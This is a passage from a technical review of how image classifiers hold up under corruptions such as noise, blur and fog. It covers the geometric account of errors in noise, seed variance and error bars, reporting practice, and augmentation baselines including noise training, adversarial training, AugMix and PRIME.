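| Motion blur | 65 | 44 | 20 | 18.0 |
| JPEG compression | 65 | 58 | 34 | 24.7 |
| Fog | 64 | 55 | 36 | 12.2 |
| Patch masking | 72 | 67 | 54 | 11.8 |

The size of the pixel change cannot be the main factor in how far accuracy falls. Patch masking changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise does, yet accuracy under masking is six times as high. Masking covers at most 30% of the picture, whereas noise reaches every part of it. Motion blur lowers accuracy more than fog does, with about half the pixel change.

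The ranking of corruptions by how much they reduce accuracy also varies by task. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, Label-free CBM had 17% accuracy under patch masking at severity 5 and 34% under fog. A mask may be more likely than fog to hide the one marking that separates two similar species.

### Noise and the distance to the decision boundary

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric account of errors under Gaussian noise. A picture with n pixel values can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer changes. Suppose this boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the picture.

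Noise moves the picture in a random direction, but only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. That part of the noise is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. An error occurs when it exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is about 0.23 away.

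The noise moves the picture by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is much further than the distance to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ the noise moves it 5.54, or 24 times the 0.23 needed to reach the boundary. Nearly all of this movement runs parallel to the boundary and so does not change the predicted class. An attacker who knows the right direction needs to move the picture only 0.23. This is why a classifier can be right on 99% of pictures with large random changes and still fail when an attacker makes a much smaller one. Doubling the distance to the boundary at the same $\sigma$ would require cutting the error rate under noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

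The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested how well it holds for them. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most pictures lay close to the line predicted by the formula. The attack can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

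The flat-boundary assumption fails in a few places:

- Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 pushed the boundary further away than the network's error rate in noise would predict.
- An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes but did worse in noise than an ordinary one, with 78.2% accuracy against 96.9% at σ = 0.3. It had probably learned to round pixels to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.
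- For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 came out as "miniature poodle", which puts the boundary at 0.246. One attack found a poodle error at 0.189, fairly close to that. Another found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

A weaker result, which concerns the noisy copies of a picture rather than the clean picture, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies are misclassified, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality for a flat boundary.

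### The cost under fog and low contrast

If errors in noise and nearby adversarial errors have the same geometric cause, a method that reduces one should often reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found this pattern for noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The results differed for other corruptions. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10-C in per cent, with shot noise averaged over the five severities.

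| Training | Shot noise | Fog, severity 5 | Contrast, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| Adversarial | 82.8 | 44.2 | 55.3 |
| With noise up to σ = 0.1 | 91.8 | 38.0 | 19.4 |
| With noise up to σ = 0.4 | 84.6 | 24.0 | 18.0 |

On ImageNet, noise training cut accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% under the most severe fog and from 9.7% to 2.8% under the lowest contrast. The loss grows with severity. At the mildest contrast level on CIFAR-10-C, the network trained with noise up to σ = 0.1 was only four points behind the ordinary one. Averaged over all corruptions, the same network was more accurate than the ordinary one (81.2% against 76.3%), so the average does not reveal these losses.

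A plausible reason is that these networks learn to ignore faint differences between pixels, which are usually noise, and fog and low contrast make real outlines faint too. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, any method that works by lowering sensitivity to the input, including an explanation penalty, risks the same loss. Results for severe fog and low contrast are therefore worth reporting separately when someone claims that such a penalty improves robustness.

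### Reliance on fine detail

Another explanation is based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes of brightness across a picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. If classifiers rely on high-frequency detail that people ignore, noise will mask it and blur will remove it, so accuracy will fall even though a person can still see the object.

Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, with added noise, and it classified 57% of ImageNet pictures correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which have the same noise plus light JPEG compression that people can hardly see.

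Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) provide more systematic evidence in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. They trained ResNet-18s on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with a penalty that makes the network's features for two images similar only if their pixels are similar. They then searched for the smallest change that would flip each decision. For the penalised networks, this change contained relatively more low frequencies, which suggests that they relied more on the broad structure of the image. Across seven seeds, these networks also did better on corrupted images, especially when the corruption was mainly high-frequency. This fits the account, but the penalty also changes the features in other ways, so the shift in frequency may not be the cause of the improvement.

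Chang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it. They studied simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. A ResNet's units normally pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Chang and colleagues smoothed the sharp corner in this function with a parameter β, which leaves the network unchanged at 1 and makes it smoother at lower values. To measure sensitivity, they blended part of one image into another within a single frequency band and recorded how much the class scores changed.

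Lowering β from 1 to 0.7 cut ResNet-50's high-frequency sensitivity from 2.06 to 1.36 and barely changed its low-frequency sensitivity. Its accuracy under shot noise fell from 38.6% to 26.2%, whereas it should have risen if sensitivity to fine detail were the main reason that noise does harm. The larger ResNet-101 and the vision transformer, which needed a different adjustment, also became less sensitive to high frequencies and less accurate under shot noise. The unmodified ResNet-101 was more than three times as sensitive to high frequencies as ResNet-50, yet it was more accurate under shot noise, at 55.5%. Chang and colleagues give one accuracy per setting without error bars, but the drop appears in all three networks. At least by this measure, sensitivity to fine detail can't fully explain why noise lowers accuracy.

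The best value of β also depended on the test. For both ResNets it was 0.8 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on a group combining the CIFAR-10 test set with two newer sets of similar photographs, and 0.9 on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. On the CIFAR-10 group, though, 0.7 beat 0.8 by less than 0.3 points, and ResNet-50 did best at 0.8 on iWildCam's shifted pictures alone. At 0.7 both ResNets were less accurate on CIFAR-10-C than with no change (78.6% against 79.7% for ResNet-50), so tuning β on the CIFAR-10 group would have made them less accurate under corruption.

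### Reliance on texture

Texture is the local pattern of a surface, such as fur or bark, rather than the outline of the whole object. The idea that classifiers depend on texture overlaps with the frequency account because much texture is fine detail, but texture also includes coarse patterns such as a zebra's stripes.

Yang and colleagues cut images into a grid of patches and shuffled them, which keeps the texture within each patch but destroys the overall shape. The networks they had made more robust performed differently from an ordinary network on these images, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a shift from texture towards shape. The more robust networks also made fewer errors when the corruption was in the middle and high frequencies. This evidence is limited because the two changes occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which of them, if either, protected the networks.

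### Features learned early and later lost

Those networks came from a study of how robustness changes during training. Yang and colleagues compared a ResNet-18's internal features for clean images with its features for corrupted copies throughout training. In the layers nearest the input, the two sets of features were most similar early on and then became less similar, more so at higher corruption severities. Deeper layers showed no such trend. Yang and colleagues conclude that the first layers learn robust features early and lose them as training on clean images continues.

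To test this, they stopped updating the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training and kept training the rest. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the first layers to an earlier state partway through training, then training them very slowly, gave 43.1%. These are interventions, so they are better evidence than the drift in the features alone.

They also varied when they froze the first layers, from epoch 0 to epoch 40, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves these layers with their random starting values, yet it still beat ordinary training. Freezing later worked slightly less well. So later training seems to harm the first layers, but the benefit of freezing them does not depend on preserving anything useful they learned early. The effect also varies a great deal between architectures. Freezing lowered the average mCE over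 four corrupted test sets by 10.8 points for Wide ResNet-50 and by 0.6 for MobileViT-S.

### Where a concept-based model breaks

Concept bottleneck models offer a more direct view of the inside of a classifier. They score each picture on a list of concepts, which a person can inspect, and predict the class from those scores alone. Zhang and colleagues compared three such models. In each, CLIP's encoder turns the picture into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding, the next stage turns the embedding into concept scores, and a final layer turns the scores into a class. Corruption affected the three stages as follows at severity 5 on ImageNet, averaged over ten corruptions:

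- The embeddings of the clean and corrupted picture had a cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
- The highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of pictures.
- Accuracy fell from between 70% and 75% to between 27% and 35%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage appears mainly in the concept scores. In a model called DCBM, this is partly because the raw scores differ very little between pictures. The model divides them by their spread, about 0.00001, before using them, which turns minute shifts into large ones. For example, dead pixels lowered the leading concept's score for a picture of a sulphur-crested cockatoo from 0.00066 to 0.00058, and the prediction changed to American egret.

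Zhang and colleagues call their stage measurements correlational, so these do not establish that the concept stage causes the loss of accuracy. A similarity of 0.72 is also hard to judge without knowing how similar two unrelated photographs are. They also trained an ordinary final layer directly on the embeddings, with no concepts in between. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell 23 points at severity 3, from 79.7% to 56.7%, compared with drops of 22 to 25 points for the concept models. Most of the damage must therefore already be in the embedding, in a form that cosine similarity does not reveal. On the bird photographs, the concept stage did seem to increase the loss, with accuracy falling 27 to 41 points, compared with 22 without it.

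Removing unstable concepts gives a rough idea of how much they matter. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each concept's score moved under corruption, removed the concepts whose scores moved most and retrained the final layer. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose in all three models, by about one point on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the bird dataset. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy.

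The explanation also often changed when the answer did not. Masking 2% of the picture changed Label-free CBM's leading concept for 48% of ImageNet pictures, but lowered accuracy only from 75.5% to 72%. Making explanations like these much steadier might therefore prevent very few errors.

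## Repeating runs: random seeds, tuning and error bars

Methods for improving corruption robustness often raise accuracy on corrupted images by only a few points. To judge a gain that small, we need to know how much accuracy varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

### What a seed changes

A seed fixes the starting parameters, the order of the training images, and the random crops and flips applied to them. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gave each of these three its own seed and found that varying any one was enough to make runs differ. After 64 epochs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation in test accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only the starting parameters varied and 0.160 when all three did.

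Training amplifies tiny differences between networks. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks gave different predictions on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. Adding a penalty to the loss also changes the first update, so using the same seed for the baseline and the penalised network does not remove chance from the comparison.

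Fixing the random seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it shows only one of the results the method could have produced. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists relying on a single fixed seed as a risky practice in natural language processing, and reports risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 papers.

### Clean accuracy varies little

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned three ImageNet networks with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs differed by up to about 0.5. Every run of a network started from the same pretrained weights with a new final layer, so Picard expects training from scratch to vary more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83% over 10,000 short runs from scratch. A range tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is better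 for comparing studies.

Picard took these results to mean that some seeds are intrinsically better. Jordan's evidence suggests otherwise, at least for clean images. Jordan trained 60,000 networks and split the CIFAR-10 test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so most of their advantage on the first half was luck with particular images.

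To separate this luck from real differences between networks, Jordan subtracts the variance that would arise if errors on different images were independent:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S$ is the error rate on a test set of n images, $\mathrm{err}_i$ is 1 if the network gets image i wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variances are across runs. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.149 points on the test set and 0.033 after the correction.

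### Why corrupted accuracy varies more

After the same correction, accuracy varies more between runs on shifted data. Across 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, Jordan's corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.181 on ImageNet-R and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. Networks that are equally accurate on photographs can therefore differ in how well they recognise drawings.

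In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found larger differences under corruption. They trained 50 ResNet-50s with different seeds and fine-tuned BiT, a larger pretrained network, 30 times. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent at severity 5, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
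|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

With 50,000 test images, chance variation that is independent across images could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. The standard deviation of 2.4 points under pixelation must therefore come mostly from real differences between the networks.

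D'Amour and colleagues attribute these differences to underspecification, which means that many different networks fit the training data and do equally well on clean test images, so the training procedure does not favour one over another. One network might recognise a dog mainly by its fur and another mainly by its outline. Both would classify clean photographs correctly, but pixelation would reduce the first one's accuracy more. Across runs, clean accuracy had no detectable correlation with accuracy under any of the corruptions. Accuracies under different corruptions had no detectable correlation with each other either, so an average over fifteen corruptions should vary less than accuracy on a single one.

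### Certified robustness across seeds

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports much larger variation between seeds. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested each on 100 digits. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that changing each pixel by up to ε cannot alter the network's answer. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Certified robustness at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

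The 29-point variation is in certified robustness, which, like adversarial robustness, concerns the worst small change to a picture, not an average over corruptions. It does not mean that accuracy under noise or blur varies by that amount. The definition also requires the answer to stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. If the program finds no proof within its five-minute limit, the picture counts as uncertified even if no harmful change exists.

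Much of the spread reflects how steeply certified robustness falls as ε grows. The average was 81.6% at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, a fall of about 30 points for each 0.001. Two networks could therefore differ by 30 points because one tolerates changes about a seventh larger. Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which helps keep the spread in clean accuracy small. The number of digits certified among the first 50 had a correlation of at least 0.966 with the number among the other 50, so the differences between networks were not just luck with the chosen digits. On a second dataset, pictures of Mars with and without frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points and the corresponding correlation fell as low as 0.311.

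### Eight runs against one baseline

*Suppress and Diversify* lists its results for eight seeds, which makes it a useful worked example. The method changes a network's first layer early in training, in four steps:

1. During the first five epochs, the program compares the layer's outputs for clean pictures and for copies with altered contrast and added noise.
2. It stores the set of filters with the best score, which rewards similar outputs and gives some preference to later epochs.
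3. It keeps the half of those filters that corruption affects least, and replaces the other half with shuffled and flipped or transposed copies of them.
4. Training then continues as usual with these filters frozen.

With a ResNet-50, the method raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 42.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

The eight seeds are for the smaller ResNet-18. Its ImageNet-C accuracies were 34.2, 35.1, 34.9, 35.3, 35.4, 35.0, 35.8 and 37.6%, against 32.9% for a single baseline run. The mean is 35.4. Three different numbers can follow it after a "±" sign:

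- The **standard deviation**, s, describes how far individual runs scatter. Here it is 1.0 points, and more runs would estimate it better but not shrink it.
- The **standard error**, $s/\sqrt{n}$, describes the uncertainty of the mean of n runs. For eight runs it is 0.35 points, and four times as many runs would halve it.
- The **95% confidence interval** is the mean plus or minus t standard errors, where t is 2.36 for eight runs. It runs from 34.6 to 36.2. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the method's true average.

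The paper describes the variance as minimal, which is fair for clean accuracy, where the standard deviation is 0.14 points, but the standard deviation for corrupted accuracy is seven times as large. Leaving out the last seed would halve it to 0.5 points. There is no good reason to exclude that run, because the same network also did best on ImageNetV2-C, and the two sets of corrupted accuracies have a correlation of 0.99 across all eight runs. Its advantage therefore carried over to new photographs, although the corruptions were the same.

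All eight runs beat the baseline, but they are all compared with the same baseline run, so the eight comparisons are not independent. If the method had no effect, the baseline would be a ninth draw from the same distribution and would come last one time in nine.

A calculation with confidence intervals leads to a similar degree of caution. The estimated gain is 2.5 points, but its uncertainty depends on what one assumes about the baseline:

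| Comparison | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| Eight runs against 32.9 as an exact figure | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Eight runs against one baseline run, if baseline runs also have a standard deviation of 1.0 | 0.0 to 5.0 |
| Eight runs against eight baseline runs with a mean of 32.9 and a standard deviation of 1.0 | 1.4 to 3.6 |

The first row shows only whether the method on average beats that particular network. The second comes closer to showing whether it beats ordinary training, which is what a reader wants to know. A gain looks likely there, but its size is very uncertain. The third row is hypothetical and shows how much seven more baseline runs would reduce the uncertainty. Ordinary training may well vary less than this method, which adds random shuffles of its own. If so, the second interval is too wide, but one baseline run isn't enough to tell.

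The paper's smaller comparisons are less reliable. Six ways of altering the copied filters gave accuracies between 34.9% and 35.6%, a spread smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. The paper's stated default settings scored from 34.3% to 35.6% in different comparisons. Using only the selection step, without the altered copies, raised accuracy by 0.6 points. None of these gaps is good evidence for one design over another. Moving the method to deeper layers lowered accuracy steadily, from 34.8% to 30.6%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

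### Which variation an error bar covers

An error bar reflects only what changed between runs. When each run trains from scratch with a new seed, it includes variation from the whole training process. D'Amour and colleagues' 30 BiT runs all start from the same pretrained network, so their spread reflects only variation from fine-tuning. A different pretraining run might shift all 30 results together.

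Some experiments vary the choice of classes between runs. Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer three times, each time on a different random set of 500 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 35.1% before fine-tuning to an average of 41.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A single baseline figure is reasonable here because the question is whether fine-tuning improves that network. The result does not show that other pretrained networks would gain as much.

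Redrawing the noise at test time changes the measured accuracy even when the network stays the same. If the noise is drawn independently for each of n images, the standard deviation of accuracy is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or half a percentage point for 10,000 images. Averaging one network's accuracy over a hundred noise draws can make this error very small, but does not measure variation between training runs. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) reports that stored and in-memory corruptions sometimes give significantly different scores, so every method in a comparison needs to be tested on the same version.

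Pairing can reduce the uncertainty when two methods share a source of variation. For paired runs of methods A and B, the variance of the difference is

$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B$$

where r is the correlation between the paired results, and the standard error of the average difference is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$. With both standard deviations at 1.0, $s_d$ is 1.41 if r = 0 and 0.63 if r = 0.8. Sharing a pretrained network, a set of classes or the test noise may well produce a high r. Sharing only a seed in a long training run from scratch probably will not, given how quickly Jordan's nearly identical networks diverged. In that case, the unpaired standard error, $\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}$, is the natural choice.

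### Choosing λ without the test corruptions

Suppose eight values of λ are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Someone who tries each value once and reports the best result will, on average, overstate the accuracy by 1.4 points. If the baseline gets only one run, those 1.4 points will look like a gain from the penalty.

Even without lucky runs, tuning on the test corruptions can inflate a result by fitting the method to those corruptions. Mu and Gilmer found on digits that training on some corruptions helps little with others, and Taori and colleagues found the same for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-C corruptions. Choosing λ on the test corruptions is a weaker form of training on them. *Suppress and Diversify* compared seven ways of making the corrupted copies by their ImageNet-C accuracy, then adopted contrast changes plus noise, both of which resemble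 test corruptions, so its ImageNet-C result may be inflated in this way. This may be one reason its gain was so much smaller on ImageNet-C̄.

Clean validation accuracy avoids the leak but is a weak guide. If a penalty costs some clean accuracy, this criterion will push λ towards zero. The relation between clean and corrupted accuracy also differs from one corruption to another, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows, and it is often less regular on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C. A safer procedure is:

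1. Set aside part of the training set for validation, and corrupt it in ways that differ from the test corruptions.
2. Decide in advance how much clean accuracy is an acceptable loss.
3. Train with several values of λ, including zero, using at least three seeds for each.
4. Choose the λ with the best average accuracy on the corrupted validation images, within the limit on clean accuracy.
5. Tune the baseline's own settings, such as its learning rate, with equal effort.
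6. Retrain both with new seeds and run the test once.

The stopping point needs the same care, because choosing the epoch with the best ImageNet-C accuracy is also tuning on the test. The usual alternative is to stop at the best clean validation accuracy. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, propose a rule that needs no validation images. For each training image, they compute the cosine γ between the last layer's weights and the direction in which that image would push them. Their score is

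$$\mathrm{GWA} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{excess\ kurtosis}(\gamma) + 1.2}$$

The kurtosis term lowers the score when a few images have extreme values. The rule picks the epoch with the highest score, ignoring the first tenth of training.

The new rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.55 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on ImageNet-C, compared with holding out 10% of the data for validation. Each figure is an average over only three runs, and on clean CIFAR-10 the three runs differed by about a point. The new rule also trains on all the data. Holding out only 1% gave most of the ImageNet-C gain, which suggests that much of it came from the extra training images. The rule looks usable, but its advantage for robustness is not well established.

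### Predicting performance under corruption

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether measurements on clean CIFAR-10 data can identify the networks that cope best with corruption. They trained three kinds of small convolutional network with many different settings. Each measure then picked one run from a group, and they compared its gap, training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images, with the smallest and largest gaps in the group:

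$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\text{gap of chosen run} - \text{smallest gap}}{\text{largest gap} - \text{smallest gap}}$$

A score of zero means choosing by the measure gave the best run, and one means it gave the worst. Random choice scored 0.394 and clean validation accuracy 0.178. The size of the input gradient scored 0.135, and the best measure of sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, scored 0.132. Clean validation loss did no better than chance, at 0.435. The uncertainty intervals of the leading measures overlap with that of clean validation accuracy, so the benchmark does not show which is best. Many measures were close to chance when the runs differed only in learning rate.

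A small gap, like a small accuracy drop, does not guarantee high accuracy. This matters less in the main comparison, which includes only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. A misclassified image adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so these networks can misclassify at most about 1.4% of their training images. But Nakai and colleagues did not fix the 0.01 limit in advance, and some of their other comparisons changed when they removed it.

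The result for input gradients fits the idea that lower sensitivity helps under corruption, but it is a correlation across ordinary training settings. It also can't be used to choose λ for a gradient penalty, because a larger λ directly reduces the input gradient. Choosing the λ that gives the smallest input gradient would tend to select the largest λ, even after accuracy had started to fall.

### Reporting checklist

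- Give the number of runs for each method, every run's result, and the meaning of any "±".
- Train as many baseline runs as runs of the new method, with the same code, schedule and tuning effort.
- Say what changed between runs: starting parameters, data order, pretrained network, classes or test noise.
- Give a confidence interval for the difference between methods, and say whether the runs were paired.
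- Report clean accuracy and the accuracy for each corruption, with standard deviations.
- Name the version of the corrupted images, and say whether they came from files or were made in memory.
- List every value of λ tried, the rule for choosing it, and the rule for stopping training.
- Name any corruptions used in training or tuning, including those used to choose between designs.
- Keep unusually good and bad runs in the average, and explain any failed run.
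- Use new seeds for the final test, after fixing all the settings.

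## Baselines to compare against: augmentation, noise training and adversarial training

Several alternatives to an explanation penalty take little effort. Most are forms of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the pictures. Adding noise to the training pictures raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from about 39% to 49%, and a more varied set of alterations raises it to 55%. A penalty that gains three points over an ordinary network therefore can't replace augmentation, though it may still be worth adding to it.

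### Noise training

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and clipping the noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The main new setting is the noise strength σ, which worked best at about 0.5. This is stronger than the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). The table gives accuracies in per cent and includes AugMix, a method described below, for comparison.

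| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, five values of σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Learned noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

ImageNet-C contains Gaussian noise, so the fairer test is the last column, which covers blur, weather and digital damage that the network had not trained on. It still shows a gain of 4.8 points. Ford and colleagues had found a much weaker effect, but they trained from scratch and added noise of varying strength to every picture, so the fine-tuning or the clean half of each batch may explain the difference.

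For the "learned noise" row, a second small network generated the noise that most reduced the classifier's performance, while the classifier trained against it. This improved on plain Gaussian noise by 1.7 points on the full test, but by only 0.6 when the noise corruptions were excluded. The method also requires restarting the second network and storing its earlier versions, so plain Gaussian noise is the more practical baseline.

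Noise training needs tuning. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports that it can overfit to the single σ used, which lowers accuracy on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues found the opposite, that a single well-chosen σ beat a range of values. Perhaps the clean images in their training data prevented the overfitting. Either way, a single untuned noise level is too weak a baseline for a penalty with a tuned λ.

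### Adversarial training

At every step, adversarial training runs an attack that alters the images to mislead the network, then trains the network on the altered images. Each attack takes several passes through the network, which increases training time roughly tenfold according to *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019).

Adversarial training has a mixed record against corruption. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. Fog and low contrast did particular harm, as Ford and colleagues had also found. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of only 60.5% on clean images, so its drop from clean to corrupted images was smaller than the ordinary network's, at about 31 points compared with 36.

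Hendrycks and colleagues found that, on average across four architectures, adversarial training lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C's corrupted images from 29.0% to 27.2%, but raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* reports better results on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, provided the attack's radius, the limit on how far it may change a picture, is chosen for robustness to corruption. The choice of radius may explain much of the disagreement, since a radius suited to resisting attacks can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. A downloaded network that was trained to resist attacks is therefore a poor baseline for adversarial training.

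### AugMix

AugMix combines several mild alterations of a picture, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing the number of brightness levels. It produces each training picture as follows:

1. Choose one to three operations at random and apply them in sequence.
2. Do this three times, always starting from the original.
3. Average the three results, using random weights that add up to one.
4. Blend that average with the original, using another random weight.

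A long sequence of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Averaging keeps the result close to the original while still allowing many variations.

AugMix also adds a penalty. The program makes two altered copies of each picture and compares the network's three predictions, $p_1$ for the original and $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the copies. With M as their average, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(p_1, y) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

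where KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree. It has the same form as an explanation penalty, but it constrains what the network predicts and ignores which pixels the prediction came from.

Hendrycks and colleagues added the parts of AugMix one at a time to the training of a Wide ResNet. The network's error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with a single random sequence of operations, 13.1% when averaging was added, and 11.2% when the consistency penalty was added too. So most of the improvement came from more varied training images.

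On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Longer training may account for some of the improvement, because Hendrycks and colleagues mention a 180-epoch schedule only for AugMix and one other method.

### PRIME

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, kept AugMix's basic procedure but replaced its hand-picked operations with three families of random transformation:

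- **Spectral**: pass the picture through a small random filter, which changes its fine and coarse detail by different amounts.
- **Spatial**: move the pixels along a smooth random pattern, as if the picture lay on a stretched rubber sheet.
- **Colour**: replace each pixel value x with $x + \sum_n \beta_n \sin(\pi n x)$, where the $\beta_n$ are random numbers.

Each family uses the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random one that satisfies set limits on strength and smoothness. Modas and colleagues chose the strengths by eye, taking the largest that left the subject of the image recognisable.

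PRIME raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.1% to 55.0%, compared with 48.3% for AugMix. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 76.1% to 77.0%. Modas and colleagues left out the consistency penalty on full ImageNet to save compute. Combining PRIME with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures using two extra neural networks, raised ImageNet-C accuracy to 59.9%. For comparison, the filter-freezing method in *Suppress and Diversify* gained 3.5 points with the same architecture.

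On the 100-class subset, training took 1.20 times as long with AugMix as standard training, and 1.27 times as long with PRIME. These figures look too low to include the consistency penalty, which requires running three versions of every image through the network.

As PRIME's alterations were made stronger on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose to a peak while clean accuracy fell. Beyond the peak, both declined slightly. On CIFAR-10 the peak came at about a fifth of the default strength, so the default settings may understate what PRIME can do on a new dataset.

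### Random p-norm corruptions

Noise need not be Gaussian. For a change δ to a picture, the p-norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and the choice of p determines how a random change of limited size spreads over the picture. A low p allows large changes to a few pixel values, while a high p favours small changes to all of them. At p = 0, the method sets a random share of the values to black or white. At p = ∞, it adds a small random amount to every value.

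In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) picked a random p and size limit for each group of eight training images, then drew a random change within that limit. Using one draw per group added almost no computation. A mixture of p = 0, 2 and ∞ did about as well as a mixture of nine norms.

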